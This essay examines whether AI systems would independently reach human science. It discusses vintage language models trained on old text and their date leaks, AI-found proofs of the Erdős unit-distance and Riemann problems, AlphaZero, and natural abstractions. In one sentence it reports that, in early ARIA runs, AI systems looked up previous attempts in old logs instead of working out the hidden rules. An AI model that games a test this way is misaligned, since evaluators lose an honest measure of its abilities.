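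The ether was a reasonable answer for the period. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists, including Michelson, kept the ether anyway. If the ether existed and the apparatus moved through it at speed v, light should take 2L/(c(1 − v²/c²)) to go back and forth along an arm of length L pointing in the direction of motion, and 2L/(c√(1 − v²/c²)) along an arm at right angles to it. Hendrik Lorentz suggested that moving objects shrink along their direction of motion by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), which makes the two times equal. At the Earth's speed the shrinkage is about five parts in a billion. Lorentz's developed theory has an ether but gives the same predictions as special relativity, so a model that arrived at it would have found a different ontology without getting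 a wrong result.

### Small models and leaking dates

Two later projects used more text. TypewriterLM's text stops at 1913, and Talkie-1930's at the end of 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compared both models with GPT-1900 and a modern model on school science questions, where guessing would score about 25 per cent.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Science questions correct |
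|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 37% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 43% |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 56% |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 4 billion | about 36 trillion | 77% |

A system that gets nearly half of these questions wrong is unlikely to discover general relativity, so its failure to do so is almost no evidence about what a stronger model could do. Royal Society papers make up only 0.13 per cent of TypewriterLM's text, although its library books also include science. Poor scanning is another handicap. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on machine-read pages learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the text raised this to about 70 per cent.

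Talkie could nevertheless write some very simple new programs in Python, a programming language from well after its period, when given a few examples. In one case, it was given a function that moves each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the reverse function by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were single lines or small edits of the examples.

Later facts also leak into the training text. Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and could give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to publication series that began before 1913. The library catalogue listed the date each series began, so later volumes passed the filter.

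Leaks were rare in their test. Even by a lenient standard, no model could describe more than 0.9 per cent of events after its cutoff. But Talkie, the best of them, could correctly date and describe only 34.5 per cent of events before its cutoff, so a model may have trained on a later fact without being able to recall it. Overall rates are also the wrong measure for an Einstein test, because a single misdated article on relativity could ruin it.

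Modern models also help to train the vintage ones. After its initial training on text, a model only continues passages, and needs further training to answer questions. Levine and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude judge Talkie's answers, then trained Talkie on conversations with Claude. After the judging step, a smaller version of Talkie had begun to answer in numbered lists, like a modern website. GPT-1900 learned from answers that a modern model had written freely. Luo and colleagues instead built the answers from old documents, restricted the answers' vocabulary to words in the source plus a short list of common ones, and used Claude only to write some of the questions.

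Telling a modern model to forget everything after 1911 is a poor substitute for training one only on older text, because the instruction does not reliably remove later knowledge, particularly when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026, *Time Machine Experiments*). Vintage models do not fully reproduce the past either. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930 and found none fully convincing. The vintage model Talkie was best at assigning high probabilities to authentic answers, but commercial models were better at writing their own.

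Larger vintage models should follow. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues planned to release one that summer at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text. In September, Yakura and colleagues still described Talkie as one of the largest vintage models.

### Could a language model make Einstein's leap?

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks more text would not be enough. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out the consequences of known rules, as when an astronomer calculates an orbit from Newton's law. Induction finds a rule in many examples. Abduction invents an explanation for something puzzling. Einstein, for example, explained why all bodies fall equally fast by proposing that gravity and acceleration are the same thing.

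Zahavy argues that Einstein could not have reached this by induction, because Newton's theory fitted the data almost perfectly. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, which turns by 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's law predicts. Mercury orbits the Sun about 415 times in a century, so the discrepancy is about a tenth of a second of arc per orbit, or one part in 12 million of a full circle. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had very little error to reduce. It could also have removed that error more easily by adding an unseen planet, as astronomers did.

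Zahavy thinks Einstein could have done much of the later work by deduction. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations but rejected them, because they wrongly believed that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly avoid such mistakes and derive the theory if someone supplied Einstein's assumptions. But he calls language models "structurally incapable" of finding those assumptions themselves, because Einstein found them by imagining what it feels like to fall. He proposes connecting models to simulated worlds where they can act and observe the results.

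By this argument, Hla's prompt about the lift supplied the hardest step. But Zahavy's case rests on one discovery and contains no experiment. Einstein's recollections support the importance of mental pictures, but they don't show that nobody could reach the same idea another way. The fact that all bodies fall at the same rate had been in books since Galileo and Newton. Zahavy also accepts that an AI system could spot the conflict between Newton's instantaneous gravity and Maxwell's fields, which was part of what prompted Einstein's work. This leaves a smaller gap between AI systems and Einstein's discovery than "structurally incapable" suggests.

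AI systems have since proved major results in mathematics. In May 2026 one disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. As 张 reports, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this a genuine conceptual advance because the system introduced small new abstractions, though it also combined ideas already in the literature. This counts against the view that models can only repeat familiar patterns. It is weaker evidence about whether a model could make Einstein's leap, because Erdős had supplied the question and mathematicians had long agreed on the axioms. Zahavy limits the proposal about physical simulation to the physical sciences and thinks mathematical discovery may draw on a different kind of experience.

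### A classical Chinese model

The vintage models discussed so far in this section were all trained on English text, so they rerun part of European and American history. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a 983-million-parameter model on 12,262 books in classical Chinese, selected because they seemed to have been written before 1840.

Dating the books was the hardest part. Liu first dated each book by the dynasty named in its opening lines, but this rule assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The collection contained almost nothing from the Qing dynasty, which began in 1644, but twentieth-century material was scattered through it. When prompted with the names of Qing reigns up to the one current in 1840, the first model gave the highest probability to the start of the next reign's name, which dates from 1851.

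Liu then had Claude classify most of the books from their titles and first lines, and deleted passages with telltale modern names. Some late material remained, including 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in a medical classic. To test the cutoff, Liu compared how well the new model and a modern one predicted the text of a history of the Qing. The ratio of the new model's prediction error to the modern one's was 38 per cent higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820, while the ratio between modern models barely changed. The new model's ratio rose slowly from the 1770s and faster from the 1820s, probably because the court chronicles that dominate the Qing part of its training text end in 1820.

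Even a perfect 1840 cutoff would not isolate Chinese science. The court had used European astronomy for most of the previous two centuries, and many of the Buddhist texts in the collection are translations from Indian languages. Liu mentions a much smaller model that stops at 1424, before the Jesuits arrived, but its author found eighteenth-century editing in 19 per cent of its training documents. There are also two Japanese models, one with a cutoff of 1868. Lüshi-1840 only continues text, and nobody has trained it to answer questions about physics.

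### What a fair test would need

A fair test of separate traditions would train models of the same design on equal amounts of text from two peoples who had little contact. No modern model could help with the later stages. Researchers would have to train each model many times to distinguish differences between traditions from differences caused by random starting weights. The models would also need a way to make new observations, because human traditions improved their theories by checking them against the sky as well as rereading old books.

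Researchers would then have to decide what counts as success. If a model passes only by producing Einstein's equations in Einstein's terms, every equally good alternative counts as a failure. For example, physicists can derive the same equations by treating gravity as a field in flat space, but a model that did this would fail. Such a test can only support inevitabilism. It would be better to score the model's predictions first and compare its ontology with Einstein's afterwards.

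The supply of text may make such a test impossible. Liu's candidate books contain about 1.5 billion characters, a tiny amount compared with what modern models train on, and the surviving mathematics of Kerala is far smaller. Researchers have begun to try substitutes. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, removes the technical terms from known discoveries and presents them as puzzles, though a modern model has usually trained on the answers. The British research agency ARIA (2026) puts AI systems in simulated worlds and asks them to find the hidden rules, which no book contains. The independence problem returned in early runs, when systems with access to old logs sometimes tried to look up previous attempts instead of working out the rules.

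## Does the mathematics and physics done by AI differ from human work?

Nobody has yet trained AI systems on separate scientific traditions, but by late 2026 existing systems had done enough original work to compare with people's. They had proved theorems, designed experiments and surpassed every human at chess. An unfamiliar proof of something people already believe differs from human work only in how it reaches the conclusion. Results that contradict well-supported human science, which would differ in content, are much harder to find.

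### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved his conjecture about the answer.

Erdős's own arrangement was a square grid with a carefully chosen spacing. For example, 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Counting all directions, each point far from the edge of a large grid therefore has 16 others at a distance of √65 steps, and the spacing can be chosen so that this distance is one unit. Using 1,105 (5 × 13 × 17) instead of 65 raises the count to 32. Larger grids have room for larger numbers of this kind, so the number of pairs one unit apart grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε > 0, the number of such pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

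The model found arrangements that give more than n^(1+ε) for a fixed positive ε and arbitrarily large n. According to the Mathematical Association of America, Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that ε can be at least 0.014. This bound improves on Erdős's grid only for enormous numbers of points. With a trillion points, n^1.014 is about 1.5n, while the grid already gives more than 8n.

Each point on a square grid corresponds to a number x + yi, where x and y are whole numbers and i² = −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems from algebraic number theory, a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Live in the Future quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who said that to do the same, a person would have needed a lot of time, a willingness to bet that Erdős was wrong, the idea of using other number systems, and enough knowledge of them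 to carry it out. Bloom credited the AI with "superhuman levels of patience". MAA likewise attributes the success to persistence with known approaches and to assuming that Erdős was wrong.

Experts quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* called the method "clever" and "elegant". Mathematicians also learned from it easily. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that nine of them commented on the proof and presented a streamlined version. Bloom and three others then used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, which held that a set of numbers must produce either many different sums or many different products.

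The same article describes how closely AI systems depend on earlier human work. Two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress on problems if they told it that nobody knew the answers, so they made the problems sound easier than they were. On Christmas Day 2025, they announced what they believed was the first Erdős problem solved entirely by an AI system. Within hours, someone pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. In January, a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 problems listed as open. The team solved four and found forgotten human solutions to nine more.

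### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the conjecture that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2. The zeros control how the prime numbers are spread out. A zero with real part β makes the count of primes up to x sometimes differ from its expected value by roughly x^β. For x = 10²⁰, that is about 10¹⁰ if β is 1/2, but 10¹² if β is 0.6.

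AI systems approached the Riemann hypothesis in steps. In August 2026 Anthropic said that Claude, when asked to settle the whole hypothesis, had instead produced a result about the zeros by extending mathematicians' existing ideas. In October OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", some of which were his own.

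On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's description of it as a descendant of an argument by Stepanov. Sergei Stepanov, a Soviet mathematician, had found a new way in 1969 to prove cases of a simpler relative of the hypothesis, about equations whose variables take only finitely many values. To show that such an equation has few solutions, he built a polynomial of degree D that is zero at each of the N solutions, and zero m times over. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so Nm ≤ D and

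N ≤ D/m.

Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by taking derivatives, but whole numbers have no derivatives. The new proof gets a similar effect from a long chain of theta lifts, a standard operation that carries a highly symmetric function from one setting to another. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, or about a thousand when X is a million.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains the rest of the argument. The chains give an upper limit on certain sums over primes, which holds everywhere between some number Y and Y^(3/2), where Y can be as large as one likes. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would push the sums past this limit, so no such zero exists. Any zero with a real part below 1/2 would be paired with one above 1/2, so those are ruled out too.

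The proof's main tools, including theta lifts, were already well established, and the unusual part seems to be how it combines them. In March the mathematician Terence Tao had said that the hypothesis would probably need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Williams (2026) recalls this remark in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* but thinks it is too early to say what new ideas the proof contains.

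The Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is hard for people to follow mainly because of its length. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent checking programs accepted all of it (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Within five days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, had rewritten it in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein's guide for human readers is 265 pages long and still takes thirteen statements from the Lean version without proving them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves out the hardest estimate.

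McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don’t even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians had a milder form of this problem with the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 by having a computer check more cases than anyone could check by hand. People understood the overall argument of that proof from the start, though. The Riemann proof may look more or less strange depending on when one reads it, since it shrank so much in its first week.

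The result is not strange, since most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis and Rubinstein's checks show that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A proof that passes such a check can disprove a conjecture, as in the unit distance problem, but it can't contradict an established theorem unless the axioms are inconsistent. Checking AI proofs this way therefore rules out most differences in content from human mathematics.

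A human mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has spent twelve years on a different approach. In a 940-page draft, he tries to extend a formula that balances a sum over primes against a sum over zeros. 张 explains that the French mathematician Alain Connes had established this formula for finitely many primes at a time. According to Mowshowitz, Masullo considers the draft far from ready. If he completes it, the same theorem will have two very different proofs, one of them written without AI.

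The AI route was also partly human. Alpöge chose the simpler problem that led to the proof and steered Claude towards it. His timeline begins on 6 October with a version of Stepanov's argument that OpenAI had just announced, so Anthropic's proof drew on work by a rival's AI system.

### Who found the Navier–Stokes method?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. If u is a fluid's velocity and p its pressure, with the density set to 1, then

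∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f,

where ν measures how sticky the fluid is and f is any outside force. The term (u·∇)u is the dangerous one, because it lets the motion feed on itself. A much simpler equation, du/dt = u², has the same tendency: if u starts at 1, it equals 1/(1 − t) and becomes infinite at t = 1. In a fluid, stickiness works against this by smoothing out differences in speed. For decades nobody knew whether it always wins.

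In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of a negative result about fluid motion, covering the case where a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. Quanta Magazine called it by far the most important proof from an AI model up to then, if it held up, and noted that the proof checker Lean had verified it.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had already questioned where the method came from. He and Alpöge were making progress on the problem in August. Scientific American reports his allegation that rumours of their method reached OpenAI before they could publish it, and OpenAI's denial. The company said it had not seen their work, and that Buckmaster's use of its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced its model. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced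 a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down without any outside force.

This is the independence problem again. As in the dispute over Copernicus, the work is similar and there is a possible route of transmission, but no known document settles whether it was used. A rumour leaves less trace than a manuscript, but it can save a lot of work, because someone who knows which method is promising can skip most of the search. Historians may still have better evidence here than for Copernicus, because AI systems produce dated logs of their instructions and intermediate steps, which could show when the method first appeared. However, the logs belong to the company under suspicion, and they would not record a conversation between two employees.

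Even proof that OpenAI's system worked alone would be weak evidence about whether separate sciences converge, because both groups used AI systems that had learned from the same literature.

### Solutions that differ from the published ones

A proof is either valid or not, but most research problems have several acceptable answers. The AInstein tests give some idea of how often AI systems choose the same answer as people. They turned the discoveries in 1,214 papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference into problems. Language models proposed a solution to each problem without looking anything up, and could then criticise and revise it. Another language model judged the results, and twenty specialists checked its judgments on a separate set of problems.

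The models produced a solution that counted as successful for more than 70 per cent of the problems, but matched the published solution for fewer than 19 per cent. They therefore found a different solution that seemed workable for over half of the problems, so they were probably not just recalling the papers.

The models' different solutions are weaker evidence that they think differently from people. Two human teams would probably also solve many of these problems differently, since there are many ways to make a program more accurate or efficient. The judge assessed written proposals, some of which might fail in practice. The models did worst when the solution depended on an analogy with another field. This weakness doesn't apply to every AI system, since OpenAI's unit distance proof depended on a connection of that kind.

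### AlphaZero's openings

Chess provides a cleaner test of independence. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game from its rules alone by playing 44 million games against itself, so it was more isolated from human chess than Seki was from European mathematics. It later played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

In a 2022 paper, Thomas McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, compared AlphaZero's development with human chess history. In the earliest recorded games, people almost always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and they took up other first moves over the following centuries. AlphaZero instead began by treating all twenty possible first moves as about equally good, then quickly narrowed them down to the ones that strong human players prefer. The agreement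 was not complete, because separate training runs could settle on different replies to the Ruy Lopez, a popular opening.

The researchers could also read many human concepts, such as king safety, from AlphaZero's internal activity. This shows that the program contained information about these concepts, but the researchers looked only for concepts that people already had.

Lisa Schut and colleagues later looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people did not have. They searched for patterns in its activity that distinguished a strong line of play from a weaker one, and kept those that were rare in human games and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. Then they gave four leading grandmasters puzzles based on these patterns, showed them AlphaZero's answers and tested them on new puzzles. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often on the new puzzles than on the first set.

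The experiment was small, with four people and a few dozen puzzles each, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. The researchers had also discarded any of AlphaZero's ideas that the weaker program couldn't learn. The result therefore shows that people can learn some of what AlphaZero discovered, but not how much they can't learn. In any case, AlphaZero's ideas were compatible with human chess. Many grandmasters now play moves they had underestimated, such as pushing the pawn at the edge of the board far forward.

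### From formulas to forecasts

Unlike chess players, physicists have to discover the rules they work with. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, by Michael Shalyt and three colleagues, argues that AI has been going through the history of physics backwards. In their account, people started with patterns, such as the Maya cycles, then found formulas, such as Kepler's laws, and finally general principles, such as relativity. AI systems started with formulas and have moved towards making predictions without them.

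BACON, a program that Pat Langley began developing in the 1970s, is one of their examples of the earlier kind. It searched for combinations of measurements that stay constant. When two quantities rose together, it divided one by the other, and when one rose as the other fell, it multiplied them. The table shows how these rules lead to Kepler's third law, with each planet's distance from the Sun (D) and orbital period (P) measured relative to the Earth's.

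| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies D/P by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies them to get D³/P², which is constant.

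More recent systems, such as AlphaFold for protein shapes and GraphCast for weather, predict accurately but give no such law. Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. They list AI examples of the first two, but put only a question mark under new frameworks. They also cite the philosopher Mario Bunge, who argued that a theory consisting only of inputs and outputs has no "conceptual handles" for criticising it. For example, engineers faced with Mercury's odd orbit could have retrained a prediction program until the error went away, without learning anything about gravity.

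The historical pattern is less tidy than this suggests, as Shalyt and colleagues partly concede. Ptolemy had principles, though wrong ones, and Kepler was looking for physical causes. Chinese court astronomers kept to arithmetic because it did what they needed, and weather forecasters use GraphCast for a similar reason. Shalyt and colleagues attribute the trend to what people reward, and deny that AI must develop this way. The orbit experiment supports this view, because small design changes led a network to represent Newton's force.

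AlphaFold and GraphCast are also better understood as prediction systems than as attempts at theories. Physicists already know the basic laws that govern proteins and the atmosphere, but the calculations are too long or too sensitive to small errors. GraphCast learned from a reconstruction of past weather that scientists had made with a conventional forecasting model, so the known laws had shaped its training data. The proofs of 2026 are explicit arguments from stated axioms, unlike a forecast that comes without a reason. The trend may therefore hold for the best-known prediction systems but not for AI in general.

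### Unfamiliar detectors, familiar physics

Some AI-designed experiments look much stranger than AI proofs. Gravitational waves from colliding black holes stretch and squeeze space. The American observatory LIGO detects them by comparing laser beams in two four-kilometre arms. A typical wave changes the length of an arm by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, roughly a four-hundredth of the width of a proton.

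Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari had a computer search for better gravitational-wave detectors. The program started from a large network of possible lasers, mirrors and beam splitters, simulated how sensitive it would be, and adjusted the parts to increase that sensitivity. In 2025 they reported designs that outperformed the best plans people had made under the same practical limits. The most successful would let astronomers search up to 50 times as much of the universe, by detecting events about 3.7 times as far away.

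Adhikari has said that the early designs looked alien, with none of the symmetry a person would have given them. One design added a three-kilometre ring of light between the main instrument and the sensor. After months of work, the team realised that the ring probably reduced quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried to put into practice. So this strange feature had a human precedent, although the program found it by trial and error, not by reading about it.

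The program tested these designs in a simulator based on accepted physics, so they could not have contradicted it. If a design had exploited an effect that the simulator left out, that effect would not have improved its score. A program that learned from real instruments could find such effects, but it would have to distinguish them from equipment faults, as physicists had to when the Oxford and Seattle groups failed to find the predicted asymmetry in bismuth.

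## How far do the human cases carry over to machines?

The program that designed gravitational-wave detectors worked inside a simulator that physicists had written, and language models learn their physics from human books. No machine has yet built a mature science from its own observations, so people who want to predict what one would find often turn to history. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

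1. Separate human traditions that studied the same things reached the same results.
2. They did not copy one another.
3. They agreed because of what they were studying, not because they were all human.
4. Machines will study the same things under similar pressures.
5. Machines will therefore reach the same results.

Separate traditions reached some of the same theorems, such as the formula for sums of powers that Seki and Bernoulli each found. Physics as a whole has matured only once, so the same claim can't be made for it. The reasons people agreed are harder to check, because every recorded case involves human beings. The orbit experiments suggest that the pressures on machines can be quite different from those on people.

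### Agreement and disagreement

People have similar brains, senses, lifespans and body sizes. If two groups this alike still developed different theories that worked equally well, we should expect at least as much difference from a mind less like either. If the groups agreed, the reason might be how nature is or how similar their minds are. Chan, Lang and Jenner make this point about psychology in *Natural Abstractions* (2023). They think similarities between human minds are only weak evidence about all minds, and that psychology may be more useful for finding evidence against universal concepts.

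Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, shows why. It multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of the probabilities that each gave to what happened. Suppose that either nature forces a certain result on every capable reasoner, or human brains happen to favour it. Each explanation gives a 90 per cent chance that two separate human traditions will agree. If the odds between the explanations start at 1 to 1, then after an agreement they are

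1 × 0.9/0.9 = 1.

Ten more agreements would leave them at 1.

Agreement does count against our result being an accident of history. Suppose all three explanations start out equally likely, and agreement has only a 20 per cent chance if the result was an accident. Suppose also that a very different mind would have a 90 per cent chance of reaching our result if nature forces it, 30 per cent if human brains favour it, and 20 per cent if it was an accident.

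| What human traditions did | Nature | Human brains | Accident | Chance that a different mind agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known yet | 33% | 33% | 33% | 47% |
| Two agreed | 45% | 45% | 10% | 56% |
| A great many agreed | 50% | 50% | 0% | 60% |
| Two disagreed | 10% | 10% | 80% | 28% |

These percentages are invented, but others would give the same pattern as long as nature and human brains predict human agreement equally well. With these percentages, human agreement can never raise the last column above 60 per cent, while a single disagreement cuts it to 28 per cent.

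Agreement from one very different mind would be stronger evidence that nature forces a result than any number of human agreements. If two human traditions had already agreed, it would raise the probability of that explanation from 45 to 72 per cent. But if a machine had learned the result from human books, its agreement would be equally likely under all three explanations, and the probabilities would not change.

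Disagreements between human sciences are relevant here only if the sciences were equally successful, and there are hardly any such cases. Some disagreements also had causes that machines may not share. For instance, Lysenko's biology lasted because Stalin supported it. But a machine with a narrow task could easily miss something, as Chinese astronomers missed the evection, an irregularity in the Moon's motion.

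### Ideas that are hard to miss

The case for nature would be stronger if some ideas were so simple that almost any search would find them. Minsky (1985), a founder of AI research, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* that arithmetic is one. He and a student, Daniel Bobrow, examined the few thousand simplest Turing machines, which are idealised computers that follow a small set of rules. Most of them stopped, erased their input or repeated the same steps for ever. All those that did anything interesting repeatedly lengthened a string of symbols by one, which is a form of counting.

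Minsky explained this by saying that simple ideas are sparse. There are few short sets of rules, so nothing that closely resembles arithmetic is equally simple. For example, if 139 equals 145, then 6 equals 0 and 4 + 5 equals 3. Minsky considered such systems useless for keeping track of real things, although Chinese calendar-makers used a similar system when they worked with remainders.

This is a good reason to credit mathematics, not the human brain, for the agreement between Seki and Bernoulli. It does not reach very far into physics. Minsky called his own arguments "very weak", thought they might apply only to the early stages of a mind's evolution, and expected sparseness to fail for complicated ideas. General relativity is much more complicated than counting. Stephen Wolfram, writing on Wolfram Science, doubts that every advanced intelligence would care even about prime numbers, because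 very simple systems can generate them and little human technology depends on them. (Much online encryption does.)

Minsky also argued that every mind has to break the world into objects and causes because its time, space and materials are limited. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion possible combinations of features, so a mind that compared only whole scenes would never see the same thing twice and could not learn from experience. This argument bears directly on ontology, but it gets weaker as resources become less scarce.

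### Other senses and other questions

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher expected alien science to be very different from ours. He rejected the argument that there can be only one science because there is only one world. He agreed that exactly the same question about nature would have the same answer for everyone, but thought that creatures with other senses and needs would ask different questions. Intelligent porpoises might have an excellent theory of moving water and no crystallography, while mole-like creatures might never think of optics. Some aliens might have a mathematics that compares things without numbers. Rescher also doubted that a theory's success shows it to be true. Creatures that learn by trial and error can evolve only where mistakes are not always fatal, so a theory can be quite wrong and still work.

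Instruments weaken the part of this argument about the senses. People cannot sense radio waves or gravitational waves, but they study both with instruments. Porpoises who wanted to explain why water freezes would eventually need a theory of molecules, which would bring them close to crystallography. Differences in what creatures want to know could last much longer than differences caused by their senses.

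Planetary Radio's *Do Aliens Speak Physics?* (2025), an interview about a book published that year by the physicist Daniel Whiteson and the cartoonist Andy Warner, describes how they separate the questions a civilisation asks from the answers it reaches. They start with the number of civilisations that might contact us and multiply it by four fractions: those that do science, those we could communicate with, those that ask similar questions and those that reach similar answers. If each fraction were a half, one civilisation in 16 would be left. Language models learned from our writing, so communication is much less of an obstacle with them, and most of the doubt is about whether they would ask similar questions and reach similar answers.

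Technology does not require theory either. Whiteson and Warner, in *What If Aliens Don’t Actually Do Science?*, point out that people made fine swords and bread long before they knew why their methods worked. These people made up explanations anyway, sometimes involving gods. Whiteson and Warner wonder whether all intelligent beings want explanations or only humans do. Prediction systems such as AlphaFold show that a machine can at least be very useful without wanting to explain anything.

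Simons (2021), in *A Philosophy of First Contact*, draws a gloomier view from the novelist Stanisław Lem, who wrote of the "myth of our cognitive universality". In Lem's *Solaris*, scientists build a discipline around a living ocean without reaching one indisputable conclusion. Simons thinks they lacked the right questions as well as the answers. A novel is not evidence, but Nakayama and Yabuuti had a similar experience on a small scale, spending decades looking for geometry in the Shoushi li's Jupiter table.

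### Memory, inputs, books and copies

Machines have much more memory and computing power than people, so they have less need for compact laws. A table of Venus's position at every hour for a thousand years would have about 8.8 million entries, far too many for a Babylonian scribe but easy to store on a phone. This makes machines less likely to share our formulations and perhaps our ontology. The orbit experiments fit this pattern, because networks represented Newton's force best when they could use very little past data.

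Compact laws still have advantages, since the table of Venus would not help predict the path of a new comet. The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that all computation uses resources, so every learner has some reason to compress what it knows. An atom-by-atom description of an apple needs about 10²⁵ numbers, but a few, such as its position and momentum, are often enough.

Different inputs push machines towards different concepts and questions. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two hypothetical systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. If the second system had no concept of blue, most people would blame the camera and not conclude that blue is an unnatural concept. Blaming the camera is reasonable, but people who believe in universal concepts could explain away almost any disagreement in the same way. The galaxy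 experiment is more encouraging for them because, among the networks trained on pictures, the better ones were more like a network trained on spectra.

Training on human text pushes models strongly towards our questions, notation and ontology.

Copying a model also copies its errors. If ten independent reviewers each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a flaw in an argument, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If ten copies of a model share the same blind spots, that chance could stay close to 20 per cent. Copies would therefore tend to agree with one another, whether or not they agree with us. Physicists could compare the first bismuth results with those of other groups, but a community of copies might keep a mistaken theory for longer because its members could all miss the same error.

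### Natural abstractions

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks the world supplies many of our concepts. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he observes that most details of a system have no predictable effect on anything far away, so a short summary is enough to predict its distant effects. The hypothesis is that people's everyday concepts are such summaries, and that a wide variety of other minds will learn them too. For example, if balls bounce around a box without losing energy, tiny uncertainties grow until nobody can predict where any one ball will be. But the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, so any mind trying to predict the system has to rely on those.

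Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a related theorem. It concerns two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden quantities. Alice can be sure that Bob's quantity determines hers if hers has two properties:

- **Mediation:** once its value is known, one part of the world gives no further information about another.
- **Redundancy:** its value can be worked out from either part alone.

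The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Every large chunk of the gas has the same temperature, and someone who knows it learns nothing more about the molecules in one chunk by examining those in another.

The proof starts from the requirement that Bob's quantity account for everything the two parts have in common. That includes Alice's quantity, since either part reveals it, so Bob's quantity must determine hers. The guarantee fails without this redundancy. Bob might have no real theory and use the raw data from one part as his hidden quantity. If that part alone did not reveal Alice's quantity, his quantity would not determine hers.

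The theorem also holds approximately. If a coin's bias is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, two batches of 1,000 flips will favour the same side about 98 per cent of the time. Someone who knows the exact bias can therefore nearly always tell which side a batch favoured, even if they have never thought of coins as having a favoured side.

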